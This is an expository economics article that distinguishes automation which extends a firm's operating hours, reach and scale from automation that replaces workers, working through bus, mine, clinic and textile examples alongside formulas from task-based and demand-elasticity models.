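# Automation that extends operating limits and automation that replaces workers

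## Two ways machines change work

Automation is the use of machines and software to do work with little or no human effort. It took over much of spinning and weaving in the Industrial Revolution and much of farm labor over the next century and a half, and it is now spreading to office work through artificial intelligence (AI). Most discussion of automation is about replacing workers, but firms also use machines where nobody was working before, with quite different consequences for workers and owners.

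Suppose a bus company whose last service leaves at eleven at night buys one driverless minibus. If the minibus runs from eleven until six in the morning, people who would have stayed at home can now travel, and no driver at the company loses a shift, because no driver had that shift. If the company instead puts the minibus on a morning route that a driver has worked for years, passengers get the same buses at the same times and the company needs one driver fewer. The vehicle and its software are identical in both cases. (Some of the night passengers would have taken a taxi, so the contrast is a little cleaner than life. The taxi drivers' lost fares are a problem about competitors, and they can wait.)

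An operating envelope is the range of hours, places, conditions and volumes within which a worker, machine or organization can operate. Envelope expansion is automation that widens this range, so output rises above what the same people and equipment could produce before. Substitution is automation that does tasks people were doing, so the same output needs less human work. The night minibus is an example of envelope expansion, and the morning minibus is an example of substitution. Economists have finer classifications of technologies, including one with five categories, but these two are enough to begin with.

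### Where the word comes from

Engineers took up the word "envelope" in aviation. The stress on an airplane's structure depends on its speed and on how sharply it maneuvers. Engineers therefore chart airspeed against load factor, the lift on the wings divided by the plane's weight, and draw a line around the combinations the plane has to withstand. Under a US airworthiness rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* (2002), an airplane must meet the strength requirements at every combination on or inside that line. Because the limit applies to combinations, a speed that is safe in level flight may be unsafe in a hard turn. Similarly, a minibus that runs safely in the dark, and safely in the rain, may not run safely in the rain at night.

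Pilots also use "envelope" more loosely. NASA (2026) describes the flight envelope of the X-59, an experimental jet built to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, as "the areas and speeds where it should be able to operate safely". The jet reached its target cruise speed of Mach 1.4 and its target altitude of 55,000 feet fairly early in the program. Much of the remaining testing has covered the rest of the envelope, including low altitudes and speeds.

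"Envelope expansion" is also a flight-test term. Before the X-59's second flight, NASA (2026) used it for the process of flying the jet faster and higher while checking safety and performance, from about 230 miles an hour at 12,000 feet to 260 at 20,000 and eventually about 925 at 55,000. The pilots test whether the jet can fly at speeds and altitudes its designers already believe it can reach. The economic sense is broader and covers any automation that lets people or equipment work at times, in places or at volumes that were not possible before.

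Driverless vehicles also have an envelope, which engineers call the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the driving system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, mentions limits of environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles an hour. In 2021 NIST, the US standards agency, proposed an "operating envelope specification", a structured description of the driving environment that developers, safety assessors and road designers could use to judge whether conditions suit an automated vehicle.

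In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe a system's operating limits: its geographic area, roads, speed limits, weather and lighting, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

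A machine with a wide design domain can extend a company's operating limits or only replace its workers, depending on how the company uses it. An automated bus that runs only in daylight can't provide a night service, and on an existing route it can only do what a driver already does. A bus that also runs in the dark could make a night service possible, but the company might still put it on the morning route. The effect on jobs and output therefore depends on the operating envelope of the whole bus service, which can stay the same even when the machine's own envelope is very wide.

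### Hours, reach and scale

An operation can extend its hours, its reach or its scale. Hours are the simplest. A service that ran from six in the morning until eleven at night covered 119 hours a week, and the night minibus extends it to all 168. For machines and plants, economists track the workweek of capital, the number of hours a week that the equipment is in use.

The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines productivity as output per unit of input and adds that, by definition, its growth does not come from working longer hours. When a driver takes a double shift, for example, the company provides more service from more hours of work, and output per hour stays the same. When the driverless bus runs through the night, service grows but human hours do not, so output per hour of labor rises. It also rises in the morning case, where service stays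 the same and human hours fall. Labor productivity can therefore rise whether machines extend service or reduce human hours.

Reach includes the places and conditions in which a service can run. The minibus might go up a lane with four passengers a day, where fares would never cover a driver's wages, or run in fog that keeps the other buses in the depot. Tools can also extend the reach of a person's skill. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quotes a group of authors on tools that help experts and "extend their expertise to places it could not go unassisted". Their examples include tools for teachers, electricians' assistants and patent examiners, and they suggest that AI-assisted hearing aids could let some people do more on the job. They add that such tools can be useful even if they make mistakes, because the expert is still there.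 A driverless bus has no driver to correct its mistakes, and under the UN rules an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

Scale is the volume of work, or the number of machines, that one person can handle. One control room employee might monitor six minibuses and help when one gets stuck. NIST counts remote operators among the potential users of its specification. The two patterns are hard to tell apart by observation here, because a company with one supervisor for six buses may be running six routes where it could otherwise afford only one, or it may have dismissed five drivers.

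### Jobs as bundles of tasks

To follow what happens to the drivers, economists break production into tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the example of a shirt. The tasks are designing it, extracting the fibers, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts, and marketing, transporting and selling the shirt. Either people or capital (machines and software) can do each task. In this view, automation is technology that lets capital take over a task from people.

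*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard model, in which a firm assigns each task to labor or capital, whichever has the lower unit cost. As machines improve or get cheaper, firms assign them more tasks.

The standard model starts from a list of tasks that must get done, so it always compares a worker with a machine. It leaves out work that would not be done at all without the machine, as some invented figures for the minibus show. Suppose a driver costs $30 an hour and the driving system $15, ignoring the vehicle itself. By day the route takes in $60 an hour, so the company was already paying a driver, and the cheaper system replaces the driver. At night the route takes in only $20 an hour, which is too little to pay a driver but enough to pay for the system, so the company can add a night route that did not exist before.

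A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines seldom take over all of them at once. A driving system steers the bus, but a bus driver also sells tickets, helps passengers in wheelchairs board, and deals with disruptive riders. The company must either keep someone on for these tasks or let the service get worse. David Autor, an economist at MIT, stresses this bundling because the same task can play different roles in different occupations. His lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contrast ride-hailing, where the technology removed the expertise but the labor may remain, with accounting, where it removed supporting tasks and left the expertise in place.

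Within a single task, a machine competes with a worker, but different tasks complement each other. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that welding a car's chassis cannot substitute for fitting its brakes, since a finished car needs both. If machines speed up every step but one, the remaining step becomes a bottleneck that limits total output. Autor links bottlenecks to the demand for labor. As long as some tasks need people, the output added by an extra hour of their work grows in step with the economy. If machines could do every task, an hour of human work would be worth only the computing it saved, however rich the economy became.

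The task view is weakest at explaining what happens to workers during the transition. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the basic models compare the economy before and after a change and assume that displaced workers move smoothly into other work, possibly at lower pay. Real workers may go months without a job or find that their skills do not fit the vacancies.

### Displacement, output, elasticity and labor share

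The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labor when machines take over tasks. The company that gives its morning route to the minibus no longer needs a driver for that route. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite tractors and combine harvesters, which displaced large numbers of farm workers.

The output effect works in the opposite direction. It is the rise in demand for labor when cheaper or wider production increases sales. If the driverless bus lets the company cut fares, and more people ride, the company may need more mechanics and cleaners. Acemoglu and Restrepo call their version the "productivity effect": automation lowers costs, which increases the demand for labor in tasks that machines have not taken. Automation raises the demand for labor overall only if the output effect is the larger of the two, and it may not be. If the driving system cost $29 an hour instead of $15, the company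 would still drop the driver, but fares would hardly move. Economists call automation like this "so-so automation". The night minibus displaces no one at the company, so it can affect the company's hiring only through output.

New tasks also add to the demand for labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and they cite their earlier estimate that about half of employment growth from 1980 to 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. The estimate shows that the set of tasks is not fixed, but it does not measure how much of the change automation caused.

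The strength of the output effect depends heavily on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If a 10 percent cut in fares brings 20 percent more passengers, the elasticity is 2 and fare income rises by 8 percent. If the same cut brings 5 percent more passengers, the elasticity is 0.5 and fare income falls by 5.5 percent. The number of jobs also depends on how much human work each trip still needs, and a short employment formula combines this with the elasticity.

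The labor share is the part of income paid to workers rather than to the owners of capital. For a single company, it is the wage bill divided by value added, which is sales minus what the company buys from others. A bus company with $1 million of value added and $600,000 of wages has a labor share of 60 percent. In the simplest case of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a change in the relative cost of human and machine work doesn't change how spending is split between them, and the labor share equals the share of tasks that people do. If machines take over enough tasks to cut the human share from 60 percent to 50, the labor share also falls to 50 percent. Value added would then have to grow by a fifth, to $1.2 million, for the company to pay $600,000 in wages again.

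Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation lowers an industry's labor share no matter how easily tasks substitute for one another. Envelope expansion can also lower it, but in a different way. If the night service adds $100,000 of value and no wages, the company's labor share falls from 60 percent to about 55 percent, even though its workers earn the same as before.

The difference between the two patterns matters for forecasts because a machine's ability to do a task does not determine what happens to the jobs. The researchers Frey and Osborne rated a group of occupations that includes payroll and tax preparation at least 97 percent likely to be computerized, but US employment in the group then grew by 19 percent in seven years, according to the National Academies. The difference also affects power, because an owner who has replaced the workers no longer depends on them, while one who has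 only added a night service still does. The risks differ too. A company that runs buses in new places or at new hours may meet unfamiliar hazards, and one that has let its drivers go may have nobody to call when the system fails.

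## How to tell the two patterns apart

A machine replaces workers if people would have produced the same output without it, and extends operating limits if they would not have. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the machine, so the classification is an estimate, and many machines do some of both.

Let M be the machine's output, Q the total output with the machine, and Q₀ the estimated total output without it. Envelope expansion is Q − Q₀. Substitution is the rest of the machine's output, M − (Q − Q₀), which equals the fall in what people produce. For example, suppose a driverless minibus makes 30 trips a day, and the bus company runs 212 trips in total but would have run 200 without it. Then 12 trips are expansion and 18 are substitution.

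Q₀ is the number of trips the company would have run without the automation, which may differ from last year's figure. If the company was about to hire drivers for 5 more trips a day, Q₀ is 205, so only 7 trips are expansion and 23 are substitution. No current driver loses a job over those 5 trips, but the company no longer hires the people who would have driven them.

The test is whether people would have done the work without the machine, not whether they could have. The company could have paid a driver to run the night route, but with the figures used earlier it would not have, because the route takes in $20 an hour and a driver costs $30. If drivers cost $18, the company would have hired one, and the same minibus on the same route would be substitution. The answer therefore depends on wages and fares as well as on the machine. Evidence can come from who did the work before, whether the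 firm had vacancies, and what similar firms without the machine did.

### The nearest standard classification

Economists don't seem to use "substitution" and "envelope expansion" as a standard pair of categories. "Substitution" is common in economics, but "envelope expansion" is a flight-test term, and many models of automation have no equivalent. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) model when a firm should give a task to an AI agent instead of an employee, comparing costs after allowing for errors and other risks. They take the task as given and leave out how the firm's scale of production responds, so a bus company in their model can replace its morning driver but cannot open a night route.

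The nearest standard scheme has five categories. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate four of them with electrical work.

Labor-augmenting technologies make workers more effective at tasks they already do. An electrician who swaps a hand wire stripper for an electric one finishes installations faster. Pay can still fall, because faster work lowers the price of an installation, and customers may not order enough extra installations to make up for it.

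Capital-augmenting technologies make existing machines more productive, as when a lighter, faster cable stripper replaces an older electric one. Acemoglu and colleagues see no fundamental difference between improving a worker's tools and giving the worker a tool for the first time. Either way, the electrician gets more done, no task moves from people to machines, and the labor share hardly changes.

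Automating technologies move tasks from people to machines, as when a robot installs cable on its own. Even if cheaper installation sharply increases demand, robots do the extra work, and the electricians' training in cable installation loses its value whatever job they do next. The loss is smaller when a machine takes over a task that needs little training. Hollywood screenwriters, for instance, welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI, which threatened the skill that studios pay them for.

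Technologies that create new tasks require new expertise. Ethernet networks, fiber-optic cable, and heating and lighting that respond to occupancy made buildings' wiring more complicated, and people had to learn to plan, install and maintain these systems.

Expertise-leveling technologies let less specialized workers do what specialists used to do. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of the pulse oximeter, a device that measures blood oxygen. With one, a medical technician can quickly do a job that once required a phlebotomist to draw blood, a lab technician to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result.

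Substitution corresponds closely to the automating category. Envelope expansion has no single counterpart but is often capital-augmenting, as when better software lets buses that are already driverless run in the dark. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) called this kind of improvement, in which machines get better at tasks they already do, the "deepening of automation". But a technology's category does not determine whether it adds output. With the electric cable stripper, an electrician may take on jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, which is expansion, or the firm may do the same jobs with fewer electricians, which is substitution. New task-creating technologies usually add output, though occupancy-sensing lighting also saves a caretaker the evening round of switching off lights. Expertise-leveling mostly swaps one person's work for another's, and the oximeter replaces human work only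 to the extent that total hours fall.

### New work and more work

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They consider expertise valuable when a worthwhile activity needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards in the United States earn about $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, although both prevent collisions. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the crossing guard's job in one to three days.

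This is why Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish more work, a larger quantity of what people already do, from new work, which needs expertise that nobody needed before. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Some of the occupations were new, but the skills were common or quick to learn, so they count the jobs as closer to more work. The pay was also low. Over the long run, though, new work has been plentiful. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

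Only technology that creates new tasks is "unambiguously pro-worker" in their scheme, because each of the other types can leave some workers worse off. Better tools can push prices down faster than output rises, automation makes skills obsolete, and leveling exposes specialists to new competitors. New tasks create demand for expertise, and few workers already do them and could be undercut. They also raise the labor share, since people do a larger part of the work.

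The mathematics behind the scheme comes largely from *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025). In its model, new tasks let a group of workers spread its hours over more activities instead of crowding into one. Acemoglu and colleagues also compared 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, while a 10 percent gain in new tasks raised a group's relative wages by 8.5 percent. These figures support treating the two kinds of technology separately, but as comparisons between groups, they leave out gains or losses that all workers shared. The gains also do not necessarily reach displaced workers. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that much of the new work since 1980 has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require more schooling than the factory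 and clerical jobs that disappeared.

The economist Joshua Gans objects to the scheme because education is itself expertise-leveling, since it makes skills less scarce, yet nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. Gans also doubts that anyone can assign a technology to a category in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues present an AI aid for teachers as pro-worker, but it might also let more people teach effectively, which would make it expertise-leveling. They are tentative about an AI search tool for US patent examiners, which might only save time or might make deeper comparisons possible. Gans's second objection seems right, and it also applies to envelope expansion and substitution, because nobody can label a driverless minibus before knowing which route it will run.

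Envelope expansion is also different from pro-worker technology. Johnson's test, as MIT Sloan reports it, is whether a tool extends people's abilities to "do new things that humans hadn't done before". The night minibus is envelope expansion because it makes trips that nobody made before, but only a remote supervisor does anything new, and the mechanics at best get more work.

### Machines that improve at everything

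Acemoglu and colleagues limit the capital-augmenting category to machines that get better at particular tasks they already do. If machines got better at all tasks, the effect would be "somewhat akin to automation", because firms would then give machines the tasks that people had been doing only slightly more cheaply than machines could.

Suppose the driving system costs $15 an hour on the night route and $35 on a hilly day route, where it needs extra equipment. A driver on the hilly route costs $30 an hour. A better night camera that cuts the night cost to $12 does not affect the hilly route's driver. A general improvement that cuts the system's cost by a fifth on every route brings the hilly route down to $28, and the company replaces the driver.

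Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo express the general improvement in a formula:

change in a group's wage = ρ × (growth in output) − (1 − λρ) × (improvement in machines)

All changes are in percent. λ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another, and ρ lies between zero and 1/λ and tends to be lower for workers whom machines can easily replace. With λ at 0.5 and ρ at 1.2, a 10 percent improvement in machines lowers the group's wage by 4 percent, and output must grow by 3.3 percent to offset this. If machines improve only at what they already do, the subtracted term disappears and every group gains. General-purpose AI models tend to improve at many tasks at once, so the subtracted term may matter more for them than for a better cable stripper.

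### Four hard cases

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson writes that the line between complements and substitutes is clear in theory but can be "trickier in practice". The same is true of these two patterns, as four invented cases show.

A mine runs a truck for 22 hours a day with drivers and loses two hours to shift changes, about as much as one Chinese mine recovered with driverless trucks. A driverless truck runs all 24 hours, so by the arithmetic above, 2 hours of hauling are expansion and 22 are substitution. Output rises by 9 percent. Langford argues in the mining publication *Skillings* that people often describe autonomy as replacing labor when its more immediate value is often better use of the equipment. Both descriptions fit this truck, because the drivers lose all their hours on it and the mine gets two more hours of hauling. The expansion also depends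 on the rest of the mine. If the crusher was already working at its limit, the two extra hours add no output and the truck is purely a substitute.

A clinic screens 10,000 people a year and has two doctors read every scan, which takes 20,000 readings. It then gives the second reading to software and screens 15,000 people, so doctors and software each do 15,000 readings. Of the software's readings, 5,000 are substitution, because doctors now do 5,000 fewer, and 10,000 are expansion, because the total has risen to 30,000. This split assumes that the clinic could not have found or afforded more doctors, and that software is as good a second reader as a doctor. The second assumption has to be tested in medical trials.

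A shop owner asks an AI agent why customers return each of 400 products. An analyst would have charged far more than the answers were worth, so no person would have done the work. This makes it expansion. If the owner would have paid an analyst to study the three best sellers, those three analyses are substitution. If the owner reads only ten of the reports, the expansion has little value, even though it produced hundreds of them. The case falls outside the new task-creating category as Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo model it. They mention that machines can take on new tasks, but leave such tasks out because they have mattered less for wages.

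The bus company starts with the night minibus and, three years later, uses the same software on the day routes and lets drivers go. Over the first year the software only expands service, but over five years it also replaces workers. The first-year label was accurate but a poor guide to what followed, because the night service had already given the company the maps, depot equipment and remote supervisor that made the day routes cheaper to automate. The night route's label can change too. If its takings rise from $20 an hour to $35, the company would by then have hired a night driver without the minibus, so the minibus has become a substitute even though the vehicle hasn't changed.

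### A use, a period and a market

The label therefore applies to a use of a machine in a stated period and market. Acemoglu and colleagues find a similar dependence on use in two apps. Empowerment Companion gives cleaners instructions for each job and checks the results by camera, while Amazon uses Amazon Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The researchers guess that the technology differs little and attribute the difference between the apps to "intention rather than technology", since Empowerment Companion is meant to support workers' independence and Amazon Flex is apparently meant to control them.

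Automation can look like expansion within one firm but substitution across the market, because a firm can expand by doing what another firm's workers used to do. Suppose the night minibus carries 40 passengers, 15 of whom would otherwise have taken a taxi. All 40 trips are expansion for the bus company, but for the city 25 are expansion and 15 are substitution for taxi drivers' work. A claim that a machine "replaced nobody" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whose workers it covers.

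### Augmentation and automation in usage statistics

AI companies use a similar-sounding pair of terms, augmentation and automation, in their usage statistics to describe how a person interacts with a model. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, sorts conversations into five types of interaction. It counts a conversation as augmentation when the user learns something, revises a piece of work over several rounds or gets feedback. In November 2025, it classed 52 percent of conversations on its Claude.ai website as augmented and 45 percent as automated. Automated use made up most of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to the models.

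Other researchers use "augmentation" differently. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts it only where technology reduces the human labor a task needs. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo warn against using "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for everything that works alongside people, because a tool that helps workers with some of their tasks can still lower their wages.

The labels "augmented" and "automated" in the usage statistics don't show whether people would have produced the output without the model. When a manager spends an afternoon revising a market report with Claude, that counts as augmented use, but if the firm would otherwise have paid a freelancer to write the report, the model is a substitute for the freelancer. When a shop has the model translate 500 product listings in a single request, that counts as automated use, but if the listings would otherwise have stayed in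 one language, the translations are envelope expansion.

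## When higher output adds jobs and when it does not

A firm that automates may end up with more workers or fewer, whether the machine's work is called "expansion" or "substitution." Employment rises if the output effect is larger than the displacement effect and falls if it is smaller. Economists have a short formula for comparing the two.

### The employment formula

Suppose that weavers' wages are the only cost of making cloth, and let A be each weaver's output. If competition keeps the price equal to the cost, the price is the wage divided by A, so when A doubles the price halves. The quantity sold varies as the price to the power of −e, where e is the price elasticity of demand, so it rises in proportion to A^e. Employment is the quantity divided by output per worker:

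employment ∝ A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

If output per weaver (A) doubles and the price elasticity of demand (e) is 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much cloth. Each weaver makes twice as much, so the industry needs 41 percent more weavers. If e is 0.5, customers buy only 1.41 times as much, and employment falls by 29 percent. If e is 1, employment stays the same.

The dividing line is 1 because, with wages as the only cost, the weavers' total pay equals what customers spend on cloth. If customers spend more in total once cloth gets cheaper, their money pays for more weavers at the same wage.

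Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives this formula and points out that faster technical change brings the same effect sooner but does not determine whether employment rises or falls. If A quadruples instead of doubling, employment doubles when e is 1.5 and halves when e is 0.5.

The price may fall by less than the formula assumes, because wages are only part of most firms' costs and a firm with few competitors can keep some of the saving as profit. If the price falls in proportion to A^s, with s between 0 and 1, employment varies as A^(s × e − 1), so jobs grow only if e is greater than 1/s. With s at 0.5 and e at 1.5, doubling A cuts employment by 16 percent instead of raising it by 41 percent.

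Over long periods, prices in some industries have fallen roughly in proportion to productivity gains. Output per hour in US cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold between 1810 and 2011, and Bessen reports that inflation-adjusted prices fell by about three orders of magnitude. In steel, output per hour rose more than a hundredfold from 1860, and prices fell by a similar proportion. These were standardized goods that many firms sold, and a software company with one or two rivals may pass on much less of its productivity gains to customers.

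### Textiles, steel and cars

Textiles, steel and cars, the three industries Bessen studied, gained jobs for decades while machines made each worker more productive, and then lost them. US labor productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making that cloth took more than three times as much labor. In 1958, broadwoven textiles had more than 300,000 production workers and primary steel had more than 500,000. By 2011, textiles had 16,000 and steel had 100,000. Employment in the car industry peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles.

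Bessen's explanation is that customers value some uses of a product more than others. *Automation and jobs*, Bessen's VoxEU column summarizing the research, describes an average adult in the early 1800s with one set of clothing. As cloth got cheaper, people bought a second set and a third. By the mid-twentieth century most people had full closets, and cheaper cloth went into curtains and upholstery.

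An invented example shows why employment can rise and then fall as the price drops. Suppose the possible uses of cloth are worth anywhere from nothing to $10 a yard, spread evenly, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. They buy 20 percent of all the cloth they could ever use at $8 a yard, 50 percent at $5 and 80 percent at $2. With the wage fixed, the labor in each yard is proportional to the price, so employment is proportional to price times quantity, which is 1.6 at $8, 2.5 at $5 and 1.6 at $2. Employment rises by 56 percent as the price falls from $8 to $5, then returns to its original level at $2. The elasticity of demand drops from 4 at $8 to 0.25 at $2.

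Bessen shows that several common distributions of values, including the normal and the lognormal, also have an elasticity above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones. Using a lognormal distribution, Bessen estimated the elasticity near the beginning and end of each industry's record:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
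| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

A 10 percent price cut would have raised cotton sales by roughly a quarter in 1810 and by almost nothing in 1995.

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. The fitted curves track demand closely, with an R-squared of at least 0.982. This is only modest support for the theory, because curves often fit well when prices and quantities move steadily in one direction for a century. The model also leaves out competing materials and new products. Imports explain part of the later decline in employment, which fell below the model's estimates in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995.

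Rising incomes are the main rival explanation. People spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer, which could explain why textile jobs disappeared. It does not explain why demand for cloth soared in the nineteenth century, when incomes were also rising. Bessen also notes that growth took off after the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steelmaking process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913. Real income per person rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, far less than output per hour in cotton. I find the price explanation more convincing for the rise in jobs than for the fall, where the effects of imports and saturated demand are hard to separate.

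For AI, nobody knows the elasticity of demand in advance at prices customers have never seen. Legal work is an encouraging case, since Bessen reports that the number of paralegals grew as software for searching legal documents spread. In an earlier version of the longer study, Bessen also found that computer use was associated with falling employment in manufacturing but not in other sectors. This is consistent with saturated demand for goods and unmet demand for services. Demand for cheap health care or financial advice could eventually be saturated too, so Bessen limits the argument to ten or twenty years.

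The formula also gives only the number of jobs, not what happens to the people who hold them. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019), the journal version of the study, concludes that automation may not cause mass unemployment but may well force workers into disruptive moves to new industries.

### A mine with twenty trucks

The formula makes no distinction between workers, but automation usually takes over one job and leaves others. A hypothetical mine illustrates the effect of this difference.

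The mine has 20 trucks that each run 5,500 hours a year, for a total of 110,000 driving hours. A driver works 1,800 hours a year, so the mine needs about 61 drivers. Another 300 workers drill, blast, load and process the ore and repair equipment, which brings total employment to about 361.

The mine then switches to driverless trucks that run 7,000 hours a year. The gain is about four hours a day for each truck, twice what the Chinese mine mentioned earlier recovered. Two control posts, staffed every hour of the year, need 17,520 hours of work, or about 10 people. The trucks can now haul 27 percent more. If the other 300 jobs grow in line with output, total employment depends on how much more ore the mine sells:

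| Rise in output | Control posts | Other workers | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 300 | 310 | −51 |
| 10% | 10 | 330 | 340 | −21 |
| 17% | 10 | 351 | 361 | 0 |
| 27% | 10 | 382 | 392 | +31 |

The break-even increase in output is the net loss of truck jobs divided by the number of other workers, or 51 ÷ 300 = 17 percent. A mine with only 100 other workers would need 51 percent more output, which the trucks cannot haul.

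At full output the trucks run for 140,000 hours. By the earlier definitions, 30,000 of those hours are expansion and 110,000 are substitution. Most of the trucks' work replaces drivers, but the mine still ends up with 31 more jobs, none of which has to go to a former driver.

Whether the mine can sell 17 percent more depends on whether other mines also automate. A single mine of modest size sells at the world price and can probably sell all the ore it digs. If many mines install driverless trucks, the price falls, and total sales depend on how much more ore steelmakers and other buyers want. If the trucks cut the cost of a ton by 8 percent and the price falls by the same amount, the elasticity of demand must be about 1.9 for sales to rise by 17 percent. An elasticity just above 1 is not enough, because drivers' wages are a small part of the cost of ore.

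The 300 other jobs may not grow in proportion to output either. A mine that ships more ore needs more blasting and repairs, but not a second manager or more gate guards. If only half of the other jobs depend on output, the break-even point doubles to 34 percent. The trucks can't raise output that much, and even with a 27 percent increase the mine loses 10 jobs. The number of jobs per ton can also fall later if new tools let one mechanic look after more trucks, much as weavers came to tend several looms each.

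### The slowest step

The table assumes that the rest of the mine can handle whatever the trucks deliver. Suppose the crusher can take only 10 percent more rock than it does now. The trucks' remaining extra hours add no output, and the mine loses 21 jobs even if buyers would take 27 percent more. The mine may do best to haul the rock with 18 trucks and sell the other two. A bigger crusher also becomes much more valuable, since it would now raise the whole mine's output.

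Economists sometimes call such steps weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a single seal, an O-ring, failed. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring in 1993. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the idea to computers. People now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

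Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much a whole economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. Let s be those tasks' share of GDP and σ the ease with which one task can substitute for another (the λ of the earlier wage formula). Output is then multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer, an estimated third of GDP, would raise GDP by 50 percent with σ at 0.5 and by a little under 20 percent with σ at 0.3, the paper's preferred value. The remaining two-thirds of the economy would limit total output, just as the crusher limits the mine's output.

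The results depend heavily on σ. At 0.75, automating the same third of GDP would more than triple output. Jones and Tonetti defend a low value by citing studies of how easily capital substitutes for labor, most of which put σ between 0.3 and 0.7. They also note that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even as computing power grew enormously, as should happen when a cheap input can't make up for scarce ones.

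The calculation also holds fixed the number of people doing the other tasks. If machines did all the cognitive work, many of the people who had done it would move to those tasks and raise output there, so 20 percent is probably too low even if σ is right.

The long-run outcome depends on whether any tasks still need people. Suppose 5 percent of tasks always do, and machines become infinitely productive at the rest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with σ at 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its old level. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, and nearly all income goes to labor because it is the only scarce input left. If machines can do every task, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, and growth explodes.

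Current statistics may not reveal whether some tasks will permanently stay human. In simulations that continue the pace of automation in US private business since 1950, the paths with and without permanently human tasks look the same for about 75 years. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks had to stay human. The historical estimates behind the simulations are fragile because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. They estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but halving the rate of automation lowers that minimum to 0.1.

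Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about these links. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, dominiccoey (2026) attributes the gap between AI executives' and economists' forecasts mostly to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

### Steps that stay human

A bottleneck can benefit the person who works at it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so one badly done task lowers the quality of the whole job. The worker's time is fixed, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends longer on the others and does them better.

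Suppose a mine geologist has an eight-hour day and four tasks: logging rock samples, updating the map of the ore, choosing where to drill next, and writing the plan. Let the quality of each task equal the hours spent on it, and let output be the four qualities multiplied together. With two hours on each task, output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If software logs the samples as well as the geologist did, the geologist has 2 hours 40 minutes for each of the other tasks, and output rises to about 38. Even if the software were only 43 percent as good as the geologist, output would be no lower than before.

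If software of quality 2 takes over three tasks, the geologist spends the entire day choosing where to drill, and output reaches 64. Replacing the geologist would cut output back to 16, so the job looks safe. But if the software's quality at choosing drill sites improves from 2 to 7, replacing the geologist cuts output only to 56 and saves the mine a salary. Each task the software took over made the geologist's work more valuable, until the software could do the last task nearly as well.

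Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure indices, which add up the tasks AI could do in each job, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, similarly finds that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the rest, while automating all of them lowers it. Both results are theoretical, and the employment formula still applies. A mine that needs no more geological work than before can employ fewer geologists once each is four times as productive.

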